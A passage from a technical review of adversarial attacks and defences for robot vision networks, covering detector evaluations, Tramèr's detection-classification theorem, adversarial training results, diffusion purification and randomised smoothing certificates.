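Dropout held up best. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it in the same way as the second network, and it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They then replaced their search objective, which was poorly suited to dropout, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector works unless the tester has tried hard to improve the attack. On CIFAR-10, the final images differed from the originals by an L2 distance of 1.1, which people could not see. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about five steps out of 255 per value when spread evenly.

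One detector flagged images that varied unusually in directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. It seemed to work on MNIST because the handwritten digits nearly always have a black border, and ordinary attacks changed some of the border pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, this difference between attacked and ordinary images disappeared. A fixed camera above a dark conveyor belt could produce a similarly constant background, and an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the belt's pixels unchanged.

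Another method measured how densely the training images lie around a new image in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image lay in a denser region than the original 80% of the time, so the method would have rated its prediction as more reliable. This fits the suspicion that many images that fool a classifier lie among the training images of another class, as they did when an attacker allowed large enough perturbations got past the iCub's reject option.

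Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, gave the attacker a network trained on one half, and tried the resulting images on a network trained on the other. Against the extra-label method, 98% of the images worked, the same share as against unprotected networks, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger.

They recommended that anyone who proposes a detection method test it with a strong iterative attack and show that an attacker who knows the method can't evade it. Testers should test on more than MNIST and should publish their code, which the designers of seven of the ten methods had not done. They should also report the detection rate together with the false-alarm rate, ideally with the latter at 1%, because an accuracy of 60% could come from a useful method that never raises a false alarm or from a useless one that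 flags nearly everything.

### Why rejecting is nearly as hard as classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to notice that an image is suspicious than to work out what it originally showed.

A classifier with a reject option is robust on an image $x$ up to a distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The theorem turns such a classifier into a slow one that never rejects and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

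The slow classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have moved up to $\epsilon/2$ away from the true image $x$. It then works as follows:

1. Run the original system on $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts, use its label.
2. If the system rejects, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds something, because the true image $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it.

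It may find another accepted image $x'$ before it reaches the true one, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $x'$ to the true image is at most

$$d(x', x) \leq d(x', \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x) \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The original system never accepts a wrongly labeled image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. It accepted $x'$, so the label of $x'$ must be correct. The same reasoning applies to step 1, where the accepted image is $\hat{x}$ itself.

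For example, suppose $\epsilon$ is 8/255 and the attacker has raised a red value from 120 to 124. The search covers red values from 120 to 128. This range includes the true value, 120, and no value in it is more than 8 steps from 120. The same argument explains why an error-correcting code that can detect any two flipped bits can correct one.

The argument applies to each image separately, so if a system with a reject option has a robust accuracy of, for example, 75% at $\epsilon$, the slow classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 75% at $\epsilon/2$.

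Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$, one can build a slow system that rejects an input if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves an image by $\epsilon$ and the system accepts the result. The classifier labels the point halfway between the two images correctly, because that point is within $\epsilon/2$ of the original. It gives the attacked image the same label, or the system would have rejected it, so the accepted label is correct. The system also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so it raises more false alarms.

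If running time is ignored, a reject option can therefore at most double the perturbation budget that a defence can withstand. Results for defences with proven robustness fit this closely. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a separately developed system with a reject option that reached 37% at 8/255.

### Using the theorem to check a claim

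The theorem lets a reader compare a new error detector with the best known robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. Many papers don't report robust accuracy with rejection, but a reader can calculate a lower limit from the error rates:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \geq 1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{ordinary error rate})$$

On CIFAR-10, one paper reported an ordinary error rate of 5%, at most 20% false alarms, and at most 19% misses for attacks with an L2 norm of up to 4. Together, these rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56%, so the slow classifier would reach at least 56% at a norm of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that norm. The paper's adaptive attacks were probably too weak.

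Tramèr checked 14 published methods in this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. These are four of the claims:

| Data and budget of the claim | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

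The 12 methods' designers claimed no breakthrough in classification. Most tested their methods against a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Other researchers later broke several of them.

Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled out the possibility that the slow classifier is that good just because it is so slow, but gives reasons to doubt it. Adversarial training can reach a robust accuracy of 100% on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising from limited data, not in a lack of computing power. The slow classifier uses no more training data than the system it is built from.

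A claim that fails this check is suspect, but passing doesn't show that the method is strong or well tested. The last claim in the table passes because 66% is below 79%. These comparison figures are several years old, so a reader today would also need a current ranking of classifiers.

A simpler check is whether the changes allowed to the attacker are of a sensible size. One of the 14 papers claimed good detection of changes larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no error detector can catch that.

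### What the theorem leaves open

The slow classifier is far too slow to use in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each could be up to four steps higher or lower, the search covers up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A fast error detector could therefore still be a practical gain over a fast classifier, even though the theorem rules out a large gain in principle.

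The theorem does not cover ordinary errors, because it concerns the worst image within the perturbation budget, not the typical one. An error detector may fail against every adaptive attack and still be very good at flagging errors caused by glare and dirt, which is all a robot cell without an attacker needs.

The proof also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because it relies on the triangle inequality, which patch size doesn't obey. For example, if two images each differ from an original by one small patch, in opposite corners, no single small patch can turn one into the other. An error detector that looks for patches might therefore do better than the theorem suggests, but only testing can show whether it does.

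*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 re-test of patch defences, found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, though their robustness varied widely. The defence SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was hardly affected. Defences that rely on complex or random processing were also relatively robust. One of these uses a diffusion model, whose randomness makes an adaptive attack harder to train. Given the experience with dropout, this is weaker evidence of robustness than PAD's result, because a better-designed attack might overcome the randomness.

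Finally, the theorem establishes whether a harmful image exists, but an attacker may be unable to find it. Someone who mails in a used laptop with a sticker on it may have access to neither the network nor the error detector. Some black-box attacks rely on queries, so the system can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on such a system succeeded only by adding a lot of noise, and argues that this defeats the attack's purpose. That holds where a person looks at the images, but in an unattended robot cell the noise might go unnoticed. Monitoring queries also does nothing against an attacker who practises on a private copy of the system.

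### Recent error detectors for robots and vision sensors

Three recent papers propose ways to detect adversarial images, and two of them concern robots or vision sensors directly. None tested an attack aimed at its own error detector.

Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, study segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. They propose a standard image classifier with a new final layer as the error detector. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a three-stage detector for vision sensors. First, a network sorts images into clean ones and five types of attack. The second stage makes ten mildly altered copies of the image and measures how much the predictions and inner activations vary. A small network then uses these measurements to make a decision and estimate its uncertainty. Li, Xu and colleagues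 (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small mask across the image and average the entropy of the predictions. They flag the image if the average is high, on the theory that covering part of an adversarial image disturbs the prediction more than covering part of a clean one.

| Paper | Data | Attacks | Detection | False alarms |
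|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharawy and colleagues | Segmentation images | One simple attack (fast gradient sign) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Boughdiri and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | Five types, including PGD and digital patches | AUROC 0.88 to 0.96; 89.6% caught by the first stage | 3.8% for the first stage |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Ten attacks | 75% to 97% caught with a 7 by 7 mask | 5% to 56% (calculated from precision and recall) |

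Sharawy and colleagues show that the attack damages segmentation, but not that their method detects it. With an attack budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, the mean IoU fell from 1.00 to 0.48. For the error detector, they copied two of a classifier's 102 outputs without explaining why these two should separate clean images from attacked ones. The validation accuracies in their tables are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, as a test on three images would give. They claim to demonstrate the method's effectiveness across various attacks, but their results don't support this.

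There is more evidence on the occlusion method, and it is discouraging. With the 7 by 7 mask, the method caught 75% of images attacked with PGD and wrongly flagged 23% of clean ones. At that rate, a robot that makes 10,000 picks a day would stop about 2,300 times without cause. For BIM, another attack that takes many small steps, the false-alarm rate was 56%. These figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, whereas a robot's threshold has to be set without knowing which attack to expect.

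The method also depends on an accurate network. With a 96% accurate ResNet-18, it sorted between 62.5% and 96% of images correctly, depending on the attack. With an 80.8% accurate version, the range fell to 52% to 78%, where guessing would give 50%. The less accurate network has low confidence in its predictions for many clean images, which makes them hard to distinguish from attacked ones.

Li and colleagues compare their occlusion method's 76% accuracy against PGD with about 47% for adversarial training. But the 76% is the share of images that the method correctly labels as clean or attacked, while the 47% is the share of attacked images that the trained network resists. A robot using the occlusion method has to stop after an attack, whereas adversarial training can let it carry on working.

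This result passes the theorem's plausibility check. With 23% false alarms, 25% misses and 4% ordinary errors, the implied robust accuracy is at least 48%. If the attack used the common budget of 8/255, a classifier would need 48% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr cites. An adaptive attack could still greatly lower the detection rate, because the method assumes that adversarial images lie close to the boundary between two classes. An attacker can move an image further into the wrong class until masking no longer changes the prediction. The attacks that were hardest to detect, such as BIM and PGD, already produced images with entropy close to that of clean images.

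AEGIS has the best reported figures of the three, and Boughdiri and colleagues also tested it on attacks that they had not used in training. The AUROC was 0.942 for PGD alone and 0.865 for PGD combined with rotation and scaling. They assume an attacker with full access to the classifier, but their attacks do not target the three stages that check it. The first of these stages is a separate network, the kind of method that did worst in the 2017 re-tests. They leave printed patches to future work and do not report speed.

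AEGIS's false-alarm figure needs checking too. The test set has 50,000 attacked images and 10,000 clean ones. If the first stage flags 89.6% of the attacked images and 3.8% of the clean ones, about 99% of its alarms should be real, but the paper reports 93.4%. The researchers may have used a different mix of images for that figure. They don't report a false-alarm rate for the three stages together, which a factory would need.

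Researchers who run adaptive tests tend to report much lower figures. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gave the attacker full knowledge of its classifier and its error detector, which looks for inconsistencies between layers. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, robust accuracy with the error detector alone was only 21% to 23%. The researchers varied how strongly the attack favoured evading the detector over causing misclassification. They also tried an attack without gradients, in case the first one had failed for technical reasons. The result is poor for a defence, but it is more trustworthy than a high figure from fixed attacks. *USAD* (2026) and *GraphRectify* (2026) also include attacks that target the classifier and the error detector together.

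For robots, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) comes closest to testing a detector against an attacker who knows it. Its defence checks whether the image features of the robot match the robot's own sense of its position. When the researchers tried a patch that left those features mostly unchanged, its effect fell to about that of a random pattern. They also tried an attacker with full knowledge of the detection method and report that evasion was difficult. These results are encouraging, but they come from the defence's own designers, and outside testers have often found stronger attacks.

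### A checklist for a claimed result

Someone judging an error detector for a robot cell can ask the following questions:

- Did the attack target the network and the error detector together, and did the testers try more than one way of combining the two aims?
- Does the report give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and did the testers fix that threshold before choosing the attack?
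- Does the attack succeed almost every time when the budget is very large? If not, the attack is probably broken.
- Do the false alarms, misses and ordinary errors imply a classifier that is much better than the best known one at half the budget?
- How many clean and attacked images did the testers use, and do they resemble the images from the cell's camera?
- If stickers are the concern, did anyone print the patch and test it in front of the camera?
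- Has anyone other than the designers tried to defeat the error detector?

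## Making the network less sensitive

An error detector does not make the vision network less sensitive, so even a perfect detector can only stop the robot before it makes a wrong movement. To keep the robot working when the image changes, engineers have to make the network's predictions more stable. They can do this during training, or they can keep the network unchanged and process its input images and predictions differently while the robot runs.

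### Ordinary augmentation

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as flipped or blurred ones, and keeps their labels. Isaku and colleagues describe it as the Danish Technological Institute's current way of making its networks robust, and criticise the institute for applying it ad hoc. Each of the three screw networks had a different mix:

| Network | Source photographs | Training images | Alterations | Failures under PROBE on unseen images |
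|---|---|---|---|---|
| origSCDM | 331 | 989 | Flips, exposure ±10% | 42.9% |
| noscrewSCDM | 400 | 1,189 | Flips, blur up to 2.5 pixels | 37.3% |
| fixtureSCDM | 71 | 419 | Flips, crops up to 20%, rotations, blur | 15.2% |

The network trained with the most varied alterations failed least often, although it was trained on by far the fewest photographs. Its photographs also showed different scenes, which included screw fixtures, so the comparison doesn't show that the alterations reduced the failures. The institute could test this by training several networks on the same photographs with different alterations and running PROBE on each.

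Augmentation prepares a network for the types and ranges of change that an engineer chose. A 10% exposure change shifts a colour value of 120 by about 12 steps and shifts the whole image in the same direction. A PROBE blotch can shift the same value by 48 steps in one small area. Only origSCDM was trained with exposure changes, and it was the easiest to fool with blotches.

An image change can still cause errors even when the training data included it. *YOLO-based Object Detection in Industry 4.0 Fischertechnik Model Environment* (2023) tested object detectors on coloured workpieces in a model factory. With augmented training, the small YOLOv5 network scored roughly 80% or more under every alteration except brightening.

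Testers can also hide the gaps by accident if they alter the validation images in the same ways as the training images. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), a comparison on images of tools in a robot's workplace, altered the brightness, hue, sharpness, noise and rotation of both sets. This kind of validation measures how well a network handles the alterations it was trained on, but not how well it handles one that nobody simulated, such as a scratched lens.

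Training on random alterations falls short mainly because they rarely point in the most harmful direction, which is why training on random noise barely helped the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. Isaku and colleagues suggest adding the blotches that PROBE finds to the training images, but they haven't tested this. If a network pass takes 5 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), one search over origSCDM's 331 photographs takes about nine hours. The team would have to search again after retraining, because a network that handles the old blotches correctly may still fail on new ones.

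### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds that repeated search into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average error after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

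The training program can't find the exact maximum, so it approximates it with a gradient attack:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image, using the network's present parameters, to find a perturbation that raises the error.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the attacked images.
4. Repeat with the next batch and fresh attacks.

In the earlier example of screws with a faint glint, the worst perturbation makes the glint count against the right label. If the screw's outline is worth 20 brightness steps, the same eight-step perturbation still leaves it worth 12. Adversarial training therefore moves weight from the glint to the outline. This explains part of the loss in accuracy on unperturbed images, because the glint might have been the only clue on a screw with a blurred outline.

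Each attack step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps per image takes roughly 11 times as long. The trained network still runs at its normal speed, which is an advantage in a robot cell.

Training with a single attack step per image would only double the training time, but it can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared single-step with ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, single-step training gave a robust accuracy of 22.7%, close to the 23.8% from ten-step training. At 32/255, single-step training gave 0% and ten-step training gave 4.1%. When training collapses like this, the network has typically learned to resist only the single-step attack. The paper's own method prevented the collapse and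 reached 3.5%.

Hardening also changes the network's confidence scores, so the team has to set the error detector's threshold again afterwards.

### Benchmark scores and the loss of clean accuracy

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

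These scores are upper limits, as the second-place entry shows. It adds a step called MeanSparse to the leading network after training, to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under an attack that approximated the gradient of the added step.

A robot cell is more likely to run a small network. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), an 18-layer network trained with an established form of adversarial training had 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation*, it was 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255 for a network of the same design, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

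Papers on robust classifiers usually don't report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies this accuracy for all 186 classifiers on RobustBench. The last column of the table uses only the classifiers for which a network of exactly the same design with ordinary training had a published accuracy.

| Images and budget | Classifiers | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy, same design |
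|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best ImageNet classifier in the comparison had a clean accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1%, with perturbations limited to half the size usually allowed for CIFAR-10. It also uses MeanSparse, so a better attack might lower its robust accuracy too.

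The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks typically misclassified about 4% of images, so a loss of 7.9 points roughly triples the error rate, to about 12%. The loss was greatest on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. This suggests that a screw network trained on a few hundred photographs may also lose a lot of accuracy, although it has far fewer classes to tell apart.

If an ordinary network gets almost every attacked image wrong, adversarial training prevents about 53 errors per 100 attacked images and adds about 8 per 100 clean ones. It therefore reduces a factory's total errors only if more than 8 in 61 images, or about 13%, come from an attacker. No plausible laptop cell receives that many. Adversarial training would be justified there only if an attacker's errors were much more harmful than ordinary ones, for example because the attacker can aim the screwdriver.

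The best robust networks lose less accuracy. The leading robust CIFAR-10 classifier is only about 1.7 points below an ordinary network of similar design, though it learned from 300 million extra images that the ordinary one didn't have. It is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5%.

Hardening a network against one kind of perturbation may also leave it open to others. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on attack testing, cites a 2023 comparison of 16 networks under nine attacks at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the networks did worse than random guessing. A network hardened against faint changes to every pixel therefore needs a separate test with stickers.

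### A robot that follows a person

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show how the extra errors affect a robot's behaviour. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested hardened networks on a four-wheeled carrier robot that follows a person from about one metre away. The person switches the robot on and off with gestures, which one network recognises in camera images. A second network turns laser scanner readings into movements.

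The gesture network was a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with three labels: *idle*, *enable* and *disable*. The researchers trained it further on 1,825 images, generating the attacks with the fast gradient sign method. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, including strong sunlight and a person in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off.

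| Training budget | Accuracy on training images attacked within the budget | Accuracy on clean validation images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1/255 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

A perturbation of up to 2/255 is invisible to a person, but it could make the ordinary network mistake a stop gesture for a start command. Training to resist such perturbations led to nine times as many errors on the real robot.

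The second column suggests that the training itself had failed. About 45% of the images showed the idle pose, so a network that always answered *idle* would have scored better than 32.5% on the attacked images. The training probably failed because the researchers adjusted only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting. The earlier layers kept the sensitive features they had learned from ImageNet, and the last layers could do little to compensate. Melis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with the iCub robot, where the weakness was also in the fixed deep network. This half of the experiment is therefore good evidence against hardening only the last layers, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general.

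### Guaranteed behaviour near an obstacle

For the laser network, Lechner and colleagues used a stricter method, intended to guarantee that the robot would never drive forward with an obstacle directly in front of it. They replaced the small neighbourhood around each training image with a "safety domain", a set of possible laser scans that must all lead to a safe answer. One such set contains every scan in which three neighbouring rays measure at most 20 cm and all the others at most 3 m. For all these scans, the network must choose to stay or reverse.

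A gradient attack can't guarantee this, because it may not find the worst scan in the set. The researchers instead used interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network. If one input lies between 0 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 3, then twice the first minus the second lies between −3 and 0.4. Repeating this through every layer gives a lowest and highest possible value for each movement's score. If the highest possible score for every forward movement is below the lowest possible score for staying, no scan in the set can make the robot drive forward.

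The ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation leaves out how the inputs to a layer depend on one another. Training has to narrow the ranges as well as fit the data, which reduces accuracy.

| Safety domain | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring rays at most 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One ray at most 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
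| One ray at most 20 cm, the others up to 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Without a safety domain, the network completed every scenario, but the researchers found a scan that made it choose *forward* with a large object 10 cm ahead. The three certified networks could not make that mistake, but they drove worse. The drop to zero completed scenarios is clear, but two failures in seven could easily be chance. If a certified network were as good as the original and the two failed twice in total, both failures would be the certified network's about one time in four.

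Lechner and colleagues distinguish errors by where they occur. A transient error is a wrong answer surrounded by right ones, a conditional error affects a whole region of inputs, and a systematic error affects all inputs. The misread gestures were spread over the scenarios, so the researchers interpret them as transient errors. The certified laser networks made conditional errors, since the two milder ones failed only while the robot was driving forward, close to the border of the forbidden region.

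Waiting for several matching predictions can filter out transient errors, as the two-second rule did in the card-picking robot, but not conditional errors, which recur each time the robot enters the same situation.

The paper also gives a theorem that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. The theorem shows that the average error inside the safety domains is no higher than outside. The error inside is at most $\delta$ because training continues until it is. The error outside is at least $\delta$ because the theorem assumes that the network can't fit its training data any better. The result therefore follows mostly from that assumption. The driving trials are stronger evidence than the theorem, which also doesn't compare the outside error with what ordinary training would have given.

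### The follow-up with 456 networks

A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem. It covered larger networks, smoother activation functions, different training settings and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to one another. It also covered adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training.

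The first task was to steer a simulated car from camera images. Each network drove 200 runs in summer and winter conditions like those in its training data, and another 200 in autumn and at night. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. After adversarial training with large perturbation budgets, no network drove safely, though the large convolutional network and the vision transformer did best. None of the adversarially trained networks could cope with autumn or night. Training against attacks made the networks worse at handling changed conditions, which matters in a factory where lighting changes are more common than attacks.

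The second task used the gestures again, but this time the researchers trained every layer. They collected 459 new images to estimate performance in use, and attacked the validation images at 8/255 with several gradient steps. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Training | Robust accuracy, validation images | Clean accuracy, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
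| ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| Small vision transformer (22 million) | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| Large vision transformer (304 million) | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, 8/255 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, 8/255, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

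Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy is still roughly ten times larger than the progress from newer methods. The network in the last row of the table does much better than that. It is about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network on clean images, but 89 points more accurate under attack. The ResNet-50 lost 25 points and was less robust, so on this task the newer methods recovered most of the loss.

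The true robust accuracy may be well below 89.7% because the attack was weaker than AutoAttack. The result also depends heavily on the training method, since the same large transformer scored 47.2% without weight perturbation. Several other networks had a clean accuracy of about 41% and a robust accuracy of about 44%, close to the share of idle images in each set, so they had probably learned to answer *idle* every time. Perturbations do not affect a network that always gives the same answer, but such a network is useless, so robust accuracy needs to be read alongside clean accuracy.

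The researchers also repeated the laser task with networks up to 16 times as large. Accuracy rose by a few percentage points at most, and no certified network passed 80%, which had seemed necessary in trials on the real robot.

Neither study used an industrial arm. The screw task may be easier because the camera and background hardly change, or harder because small position errors matter. An experiment closer to factory conditions would train the laptop cell's object detector adversarially, using attacks that shift boxes as well as change labels, and then count screwdriver strikes with and without stickers.

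### Cleaning the image first

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before classification. The simplest filters blur the image or reduce the number of colours. Diffusion-based purification uses a generative network that has learned to remove noise from images. The software first adds random noise to the camera image:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;z$$

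Here $z$ is random noise, and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the software adds more noise. The diffusion network then removes the noise in many small steps and passes the result to the vision network. The added noise is meant to hide the attacker's faint pattern, so that the diffusion network rebuilds an ordinary image without it.

Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also erases more of the details that the robot needs. A screw only 34 pixels wide could lose its slot in the image, or the diffusion network could draw a slot where there was none. On an inspection line, the network might even remove the defect from the image of a defective part.

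According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues showed that the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapses under a properly conducted attack, and a second group confirmed this independently. Earlier tests had given strong results, but the testers had made two mistakes. They had calculated the gradient through the long chain of denoising steps incorrectly, which weakened their attacks, and they had judged each image on a single random run.

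The second mistake, testing each image only once, is easy to repeat in a robot cell. Suppose each attacked image fools the network in 10% of purification runs. A tester who tries each image once will report that about 90% survive, but a robot that looks at the same sticker 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The 2025 attack also defeated majority voting over several runs. Talluri recommends testing each image with at least 50 random runs.

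Purification also slows the robot. If the diffusion network needs 100 steps of 20 milliseconds each (illustrative figures), cleaning one image takes 2 seconds. That delay could be acceptable in a cell that photographs a laptop once and then removes ten screws, but it would be too long for an arm that corrects its aim from a stream of wrist-camera images. A majority vote over ten runs would take 20 seconds.

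The evidence for purification against attackers comes mainly from benchmark images. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) cites robotics work from the same year that uses related methods to restore corrupted images before a vision-language-action model receives them. This may help with a dirty lens, where no attacker is adapting to the filter.

### A guarantee from random noise

All the methods so far, except the laser network's bounds, could fail against an untried attack. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, gives a guarantee for ordinary image classifiers. The software classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The noise in each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

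Suppose the classifier labels a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies of an image as *screw*. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, every noisy copy shifts by the same amount. How far can this reduce the share labelled *screw*?

The worst classifier for the defender would answer *screw* exactly on those copies that become rarest after the shift. For a noisy copy $z$ of the image $x$, the shift multiplies the probability density by

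$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. In the worst case, the *screw* region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, which reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one.

Along that one direction, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let $\Phi$ be its cumulative distribution, so that $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84. To contain a share $p$ of the copies, the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. After the shift, the cloud's centre is closer to it by $\|\delta\|$, so the share that remains is at least

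$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

As long as this is above one half, *screw* is still the most common label. That holds for every shift shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. An attacker who shifts the image by 0.3 can lower the share from 99% to no less than 87%, so the label stays the same. This also holds for future attacks, because the argument covers every perturbation of that length.

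But a radius of 0.58, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, allows a change of only about 0.4/255 per value, less than one step of the camera's scale. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation 21 times as long as that radius. To cover it with the same share of 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Even a standard deviation of 0.25 is 64 steps out of 255, which would obscure much of a small screw. The classifier has to be trained on such noisy images to handle them, which lowers its accuracy on clean images.

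The software can't try all possible noise, so it estimates $p$ from a sample. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the formula for failure-free trials gives a lower limit on $p$. The table shows this best case, with 99.9% confidence and an illustrative 5 milliseconds per pass.

| Network passes | Lower limit on $p$ | Guaranteed L2 radius | Spread evenly over the image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
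| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.25/255 | 0.5 s |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.40/255 | 5 s |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 0.53/255 | 50 s |

A hundredfold increase in computing time roughly doubles the radius. Running many copies in parallel would shorten these times, but not change the ratio.

For an object detector, the software would also have to combine box positions, which it can do by taking their median. The same one-dimensional argument then limits how far an attack can move a box. If the perturbation is no longer than $\sigma$, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original positions. Suppose those percentiles put a box's left edge at columns 98 and 103. At the Panasonic robot's scale of 0.2 mm per pixel, the attacker can move that edge only within a 1 mm range. For driving screws, this limit on position is more useful than a guaranteed label, but the software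 must first work out which boxes in the noisy copies belong to the same screw.

Smoothing can also use random changes other than pixel noise. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* cites two methods that apply smoothing to camera motion, so the guarantee covers small camera movements. For a camera on a vibrating arm, that could be more useful than protection against pixel changes smaller than one colour step.

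A mathematical guarantee can also be wrong if the program that calculates it has bugs. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Guarantees against stickers

A sticker can change the few pixels it covers by any amount, so the L2 norm of the change is far larger than any radius smoothing can certify. Patch certificates instead rely on the sticker covering only a small, connected area.

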